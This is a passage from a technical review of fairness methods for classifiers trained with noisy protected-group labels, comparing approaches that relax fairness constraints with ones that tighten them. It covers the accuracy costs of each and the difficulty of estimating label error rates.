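No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test a relaxing method such as CGL or FairDSR against a tightening one on the same data. The closest is *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), which tries to make a model rank positive above negative examples equally well in every group. In one experiment, the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess people's groups. Their method used CLIP only to estimate how often the labels were wrong, then guarded against that much error during training. It did better on every reported measure than training on CLIP's guesses. This favours tightening over trusting every guess, but CGL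 and FairDSR also improved on that baseline in some of their tests.

An older independent comparison is less favourable to tightening. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) ran 14 classifiers on four datasets while flipping between 10% and 90% of the sex labels. Both of Wang and colleagues' methods had poor accuracy on every dataset at every noise level, and the soft version's fairness also varied. Two ordinary fairness methods, reweighting and exponentiated gradient, did consistently well. Since FairDSR mostly uses exponentiated gradient, part of its success may come from that method's tolerance of random errors.

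The comparison is a limited test of guarantees. Ghosh and colleagues flipped labels at random, which is the easiest kind of error for ordinary methods to handle. Their fairness measure averages the signed differences between groups in true and false positive rates, so a difference that favours one group can cancel a difference that favours the other. On two of the datasets, unconstrained models were already roughly fair by this measure.

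### A choice between two kinds of failure

The two approaches fail in opposite ways when group labels carry little information. In *FairSplit*'s tests, the fairness penalty no longer had any effect once 30% of the group labels were wrong. Exempting people whose group is uncertain would have a similar result if that were nearly everyone. A robust constraint instead becomes stricter until few useful models can satisfy it. A lender could then meet an equal opportunity limit by refusing almost all good payers in both groups.

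Relaxing the constraint therefore protects accuracy but gives no guarantee about how the model treats the people exempted from it. Tightening the constraint gives a guarantee about the true groups only if its assumptions hold, and it usually reduces accuracy more. That loss can be small when the error rate in the group labels is moderate. Robust soft assignments added 0.3 points of error on Adult with 10% wrong labels, while CGL and FairDSR lost between 0.5 and 2.1 points of accuracy on the same dataset in Kenfack and colleagues' tests. Because Kenfack and colleagues used sex instead of race and had a much larger fairness gap to close, these figures don't show which approach loses less accuracy.

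Tightening doesn't remove the need for true group labels either, because a developer has to know how often the guesses are wrong before choosing γ. If 10 of 100 checked labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 points. To be reasonably safe, the developer would have to set γ at about 16%, and that extra margin would make the model less accurate.
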